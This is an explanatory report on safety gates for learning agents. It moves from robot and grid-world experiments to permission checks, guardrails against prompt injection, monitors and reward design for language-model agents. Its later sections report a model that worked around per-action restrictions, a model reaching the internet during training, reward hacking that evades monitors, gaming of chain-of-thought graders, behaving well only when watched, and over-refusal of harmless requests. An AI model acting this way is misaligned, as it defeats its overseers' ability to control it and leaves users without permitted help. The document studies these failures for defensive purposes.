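| Hopping robot | 1,000 | 100% | 624 | 0% |

By the end of training, the gated agents were perfectly safe in all ten test environments, though some violations occurred early, before the model was accurate. The learned policy was still unsafe without the gate. When a simulated run is ended, the learner loses only the reward it would have collected later in that run, which may be too little to outweigh the immediate reward of an unsafe action. On the hopping robot, the gate intervened at every step, so the backup policy earned the entire reward of 1,000 and the result doesn't measure the learned policy's performance.

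### Agreement and the loss of a second check

Suppose a shared estimate puts the crash probability of the shortcut from the three-route example at 0.001, when it is really 0.02. The gate passes the shortcut because 0.001 is below its threshold of 0.01. The learner computes the shortcut's value as 10 − 500 × 0.001 = 9.5, above the road's 5.5, so the agent takes the shortcut every time. If the learner had its own, correct estimate, it would compute a value of 0 and never propose the shortcut, even though the gate would still pass it.

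Training makes even a few such gaps dangerous, because actions whose risk the estimate understates look unusually rewarding to the learner. Suppose 100 unsafe actions would earn more reward than the best safe one, and the estimate misses each with a probability of 1%. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one gap is 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and a learner that explores widely will tend to find it. With two independent estimates, the chance that both miss the same action is about 1%. But two networks trained on the same data will often miss the same actions, so the benefit in practice is probably smaller.

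In one of Wagener and colleagues' additional experiments, a single error harmed both the gate and the policy. The gate's model gave the point robot half its true mass. At its top speed of 2, the robot needs a distance of 2 to stop, but the model predicts 1. The gate therefore let it approach the boundary too fast. Violations mounted during training, and the policy's return and safety both deteriorated. The learner's only safety signal was the penalty for interventions, so it had no other information about the danger.

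Separate estimates keep the second check, but they block more safe actions. If two independent checks each reject 5% of safe actions, together they reject almost 10%. The two estimates may also rest on different assumptions about later behaviour, as in the tunnel, and then they differ even if neither contains an error. Sue and colleagues acknowledge that keeping task and safety separate can hurt performance when the two conflict strongly, and that the system may deadlock.

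### Conservative estimates, ensembles and held-out gates

A designer who uses one estimate for both the gate and the learner can make it deliberately pessimistic. Wagener and colleagues repeated the wrong-mass experiment with a cost that started rising 0.5 before the boundary. Violations fell sharply and training became stable, although the model still had the wrong mass. Sue and colleagues did something similar with a soft robotic limb that had to stay within 30 degrees of vertical. Their simulator's predictions had a typical error of about 15 degrees, so they raised the gate's threshold to 90. The real limb stayed within its limits, but they describe the gate as very conservative. In their car simulations, higher thresholds also increased safety and reduced reward.

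Pessimism works only where the margin is larger than the error. An ensemble of separately trained estimates can help set that margin because its members tend to differ more where data are sparse. Following the approach in *Recovery RL*, Wagener and colleagues trained two networks to estimate the risk of a proposal and two to estimate the risk of the backup policy. They subtracted the lower backup estimate from the higher proposal estimate. If the proposal estimates are 0.10 and 0.06 and the backup estimates are 0.05 and 0.01, the added risk is 0.09. This exceeds their threshold of 0.08, so the gate blocks the action. Using the average estimates would give an added risk of 0.05, and the gate would pass the action. But an ensemble does not correct an error that all its members share, such as one caused by a wrong mass in the simulator that produced their data.

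Shperberg and colleagues use a different kind of check, a list of every state and action that led to a catastrophe, and block exact repeats. The list never causes a false block as long as the agent identifies its mistakes correctly. Several agents can also share it. It can't recognise a new danger, so they suggest combining it with a learned gate that generalises. The list would then catch known mistakes even if the learned gate passed them. The list suits small discrete environments, because a robot with continuous sensor readings almost never meets exactly the same state twice.

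Designers can also hold a gate out of training and add it only at deployment. The policy then can't learn that gate's particular gaps, which is also an argument for keeping some monitors out of the training rewards of language models. The closest evidence comes from Sue and colleagues, who put their gate on four policies that had not trained with it. Three of them, including one that acted at random, were safe in every episode, and the fourth, a PPO policy, was safe in 98.8%. These safety rates don't show whether the agents could still do their task, since even the random policy had a perfect rate, and Sue and colleagues reported no returns for the four policies.

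A held-out gate can also lose its independence if engineers use it to select policies, even if they leave it out of the reward. If they train 20 policies and keep the one that triggers the gate least, they may be keeping the one whose unsafe actions the gate most often misses. They can avoid this by choosing the policy with other tests and running the held-out gate only after the choice is final.

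## Permission checks and training rewards in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling tools. The model reads the user's request, writes a command such as a web search or a file edit, receives the result as text, and chooses its next step. The proposed action is the command, and the state is the transcript so far.

Language-model agents use several kinds of gates. A permission check examines each tool call before it runs and may ask the user to approve it. A classifier checks the model's output and blocks anything that breaks a policy. Network limits prevent the agent from reaching certain machines, whatever it writes. During training, developers reward the model for finishing tasks, declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones, and penalise it for violations.

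Results from drones and grid worlds don't transfer directly to language-model agents. Nobody can compute an exact safe action set for emails or shell commands, because the harm they do depends on who asked for them and why. The gate is often absent in training or differs from the one used in deployment. A blocked motor command is replaced with another action, but an agent whose shell command is blocked may instead receive a message about the block, which it can respond to.

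### How well a gate can judge a tool call

Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, collected thousands of tool calls from earlier agent tests and labelled each one safe, controversial or unsafe, given the request and the transcript up to that point. In the part from a test of harmful requests, they labelled 315 of the 731 calls (43%) controversial, so the reference labels don't determine what a correct gate would do with those calls.

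They used these calls to compare several gates, which they call guardrails. Each is a language model that reads the transcript and the proposed call. The table covers 1,220 calls from AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to divert the agent from a harmless task by hiding instructions in data it reads. The last column is calculated from the accuracy and recall that Mou and colleagues report.

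| Gate | Unsafe calls caught | Safe calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, a general-purpose model | 100% | 62% |
| ShieldAgent, built for agents | 97% | 54% |
| Llama Guard 3, built to moderate text | 22% | 4% |
| Qwen3Guard, built to moderate text | 2% | 1% |
| TS-Guard, their own | 89% | 7% |

The two text moderators let most unsafe calls through, while GPT-4o and ShieldAgent blocked more than half of the safe ones. Mou and colleagues explain that many gates flag a harmless call if a hostile instruction appears anywhere in the transcript. TS-Guard did best overall, but it had the advantage of training on calls labelled by the same rules.

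Even its 7% false-block rate adds up over a task. If errors are independent, an agent that makes ten safe calls has a slightly more than 50% chance of at least one false block. *StepGuard* (2026) addresses the imbalance between the two kinds of error by giving more weight during training to whichever class of calls, safe or unsafe, its gate currently judges less accurately.

### Ending the task or explaining the block

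The response to a block matters almost as much as the gate's accuracy. Mou and colleagues first used TS-Guard with LlamaFirewall, a framework that ended the task when the gate detected a problem. They also tried giving the agent the gate's analysis as text and letting it continue. Each cell below gives the share of attacks that succeeded, followed by the share of the users' own tasks that the agent completed. ASB is a second test, run here with the hostile instruction in the prompt itself.

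| Agent and test | No gate | Gate ends the task | Gate explains the block |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 56.16 / 26.87 | 0.95 / 20.79 | 1.16 / 42.78 |
| GPT-4o, ASB | 82.25 / 12.50 | 5.50 / 2.75 | 6.76 / 18.87 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, AgentDojo | 17.59 / 42.57 | 1.05 / 36.46 | 1.79 / 42.72 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, ASB | 95.25 / 18.75 | 5.75 / 4.00 | 7.25 / 30.00 |

Both uses of the gate stopped nearly all attacks. When the gate ended the task, the agents lost some of their useful work, and most of it on ASB. When it gave an explanation instead, they completed at least as many tasks as with no gate, and usually more, because the warning also brought them back to the user's request after an injected instruction had diverted them. The comparison is imperfect because LlamaFirewall also ran a separate filter on the input.

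Explaining the safety rating to the agent makes the gate more effective. In a version of ASB that hides the hostile instruction in tool results, 86.5% of attacks on the Qwen agent succeeded without a gate. The figure fell to 7.0% when the agent received TS-Guard's full analysis and to 26.0% when it received only the safety rating. The agent also completed fewer tasks with the rating alone. The gate was the same in both conditions, so the difference presumably lies in how the agent responded. A block delivered as text thus works partly as advice, and Mou and colleagues acknowledge that agents may not take it fully into account. The robot gates in earlier sections don't depend on the agent's cooperation in this way.

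These experiments changed only what happened at run time, so the agents never trained with the gate. Mou and colleagues name this as a limitation and leave joint training to future work. The results therefore show the effect of adding a gate after an agent has trained without one.

### What training with a readable block would reinforce

If developers trained an agent behind such a gate, the transcript would contain the proposed call, the message about the block, and whatever the agent did next. This transcript would accurately record the filtered environment, so developers would mostly not have to choose between storing the proposed action and the executed one. Deciding how to divide credit among the steps would be harder.

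TS-Guard itself learned through GRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm for language models. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same input and gives every word of an output the same score,

A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes outputs with positive scores more likely and outputs with negative scores less likely. Suppose an agent is trained this way on four attempts at a task, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. One attempt succeeds directly. Another proposes a forbidden command, reads the message that the command was blocked, and succeeds by a permitted route. The other two fail.

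| Training rule | Direct success | Success after a block | Each failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Intervention penalty of 0.2 | +1.21 | +0.77 | −0.99 |
| A block ends the attempt | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

With the task reward alone, training reinforces the forbidden command as strongly as the direct route. The intervention penalty favours the direct route, but the forbidden command still has a positive score because the attempt that contains it earned more reward than the failed attempts. Once the agent has learned the task, the same penalty can make this score negative. If all four attempts succeed and only one includes a blocked command, that attempt scores −1.73.

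Ending the attempt discourages the forbidden command from the start, much as a poor fallback led the learner to avoid the shortcut in the three-route example. This design would therefore give the clearest training signal, although it wastes the most work at run time. It would also penalize false blocks as heavily as correct ones, which could make the agent overly cautious. These conclusions are calculated from one scoring rule, and no experiment with a tool-using agent has confirmed them.

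*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence about penalties that depend on an imperfect monitor. It addresses reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing the task as intended. A developer can have a monitor flag such attempts and subtract a penalty from the reward, but this can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't detect. A monitor that works early in training may therefore miss cheating later on.

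Their alternative, GRAFT, confines what the model learns from flagged attempts to a separate set of parameters instead of subtracting from the reward. The developers remove these parameters after training. In their experiments, this prevented reward hacks, including some that the monitor couldn't detect, while the model still learned the intended task. They used only small models and simple monitors, so it is too early to say whether the method would work for a large agent.

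### Over-refusal and safe completions

Over-refusal, or declining harmless requests, is the language-model counterpart of a timid policy. It can arise from training that rewards refusing some prompts and complying with others. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from o3, an OpenAI model trained in this way. Two prompts asked for the same technical details about pyrotechnics, but one sounded more suspicious. The model answered one in full and refused the other. It had learned to respond to the apparent intent of the request, whereas a robot's gate checks the action.

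Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, reward the output instead. Their method, safe-completion training, first teaches the model from examples to choose among a direct answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that explains itself and offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning then uses the reward

r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. A response can earn a high h by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative.

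Multiplying h by s has different effects from subtracting a penalty, as in r − λc. A severe violation has s = 0, so it earns no reward, however helpful it is. A refusal with no explanation or alternative has h near 0, so the model earns almost nothing just by declining. With the subtracted penalty, declining everything can be the best policy if λ is large.

The reward can still favor a borderline answer over a compliant one. A full answer with h = 1 and s = 0.6 earns 0.6, more than the 0.5 earned by a fully compliant alternative with h = 0.5. There is no weight λ to raise, so the designer has to make the safety score stricter. If the grader misses violations, giving a violating answer full marks half the time and zero otherwise, that answer earns 0.5 on average, the same as the compliant alternative.

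To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which had safe-completion training but differed from o3 in many other ways. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated pairs of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. The helpfulness column gives the share of pairs in which reviewers strictly preferred each model's response.

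| Model | Responses rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The controlled pair is the better evidence. There, safe-completion training made responses much more helpful and at least as safe.

Automated grading on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users gave similar but more detailed results. In the controlled pair, helpfulness rose only slightly on benign prompts, where over-refusal occurs, but by more than one point on a four-point scale on malicious ones. The model thus improved mainly in how it declined. Some of this gain was expected because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and credits constructive alternatives, which the training reward also encouraged. This overlap is less of a concern for the human ratings.

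The remaining failures also tended to be milder. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe responses as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled pair, however, safe-completion training slightly increased violations on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think the additional violations are probably less severe.

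*ALTSTEER* (2026) also addresses bare refusals. Its steering method makes refusals include an explanation and a constructive alternative, without changing which requests the model refuses. This could make refusals more useful, but it wouldn't reduce their number.

### Different safeguards in training and deployment

OpenAI's statements from 2026 show how far current practice is from the fixed gate in Oh and colleagues' theorem. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the internal use of a model that can work on one problem for very long periods. Many controls for AI assistants judge one action at a time and either block it or ask the user for approval. Earlier models tended to stop and return to the user when they met such a limit, but this model often kept trying and sometimes got around the restriction through steps that could each look acceptable.

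OpenAI paused access, trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and can pause the session. The user then decides whether the work should continue. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It published no rates, and the model may act differently in a replay than it did the first time.

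OpenAI made the first version of these safeguards deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less often, which amounts to loosening a gate after training. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the weeks after it restored access, but it doesn't say whether the actions the model proposed changed.

OpenAI also monitors agents during training, although much of this monitoring isn't strictly a gate. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning with tools on models above a certain capability, and that this adds an estimated 20% to the computation being monitored. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. Staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

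In September 2026, a model in training reached the internet, which it was not supposed to do. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. A gate would have had to stop the action before it ran. If the action helped the model finish its task, a later alert leaves the reward unchanged unless someone excludes the attempt from training or penalises it.

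OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Under the guidelines, as summarised in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should avoid rewarding reward hacks and adjust their graders to penalise models that try to exploit the test environment. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

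They also say that automated graders should not see the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers. If the reward depended on that text, the model could learn to write reasoning that pleases the grader without changing its actions, and monitors that read the reasoning would lose their value. The previous section's argument for independent checks applies here.

The separation has failed in practice at least once. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* notes that graders read chains of thought during some of the training of recent OpenAI models. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

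According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company relies more on monitoring and sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. As the model gains broader access in deployment, OpenAI relies more on the model's alignment and on system-level controls. Frontier training takes place without live internet access, so an agent that later works online has looser network limits than it had in training.

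There are good reasons to contain a model whose behaviour is still uncertain, but the strict limit means the agent never encounters the live internet in training. Whether it behaves well there depends on what it learned from simulated services, penalties and other parts of its training.

### The missing comparison

No published experiment appears to have trained matched language-model agents with and without their deployment gate and then tested each agent under both conditions, as Könighofer and colleagues did with Snake. Mou and colleagues varied the gate and kept the agents fixed, while Yuan and colleagues varied the reward but not a gate. The predictions that language-model agents become dependent on their gates, or learn to avoid permitted tools after many false blocks, therefore rest on analogy with robots and games.

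The analogy could be too pessimistic. The Snake agents started with no information about collisions, but a language model has been trained on text about deleted files and leaked passwords before it makes its first tool call, so it may avoid some dangerous commands even if the gate has never blocked them.

A comparison with the gate switched off could also be too optimistic. A Snake agent can't tell whether its gate is on, but a language model can read the message it gets when an action is blocked and may work out the rule behind it. It may also notice that it is being tested, and OpenAI's guidelines include tracking this among developers' tasks. An agent that behaves well only when it expects a check could pass the comparison if it believed the gate was still on.

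A useful experiment would train one group of agents with the gate and another without it, using the same tasks and task reward for both. Each group would then take the gate-on and gate-off tests described earlier for robots, run in a sandbox, and a third test in which the gate is off but the agent is told it is on.
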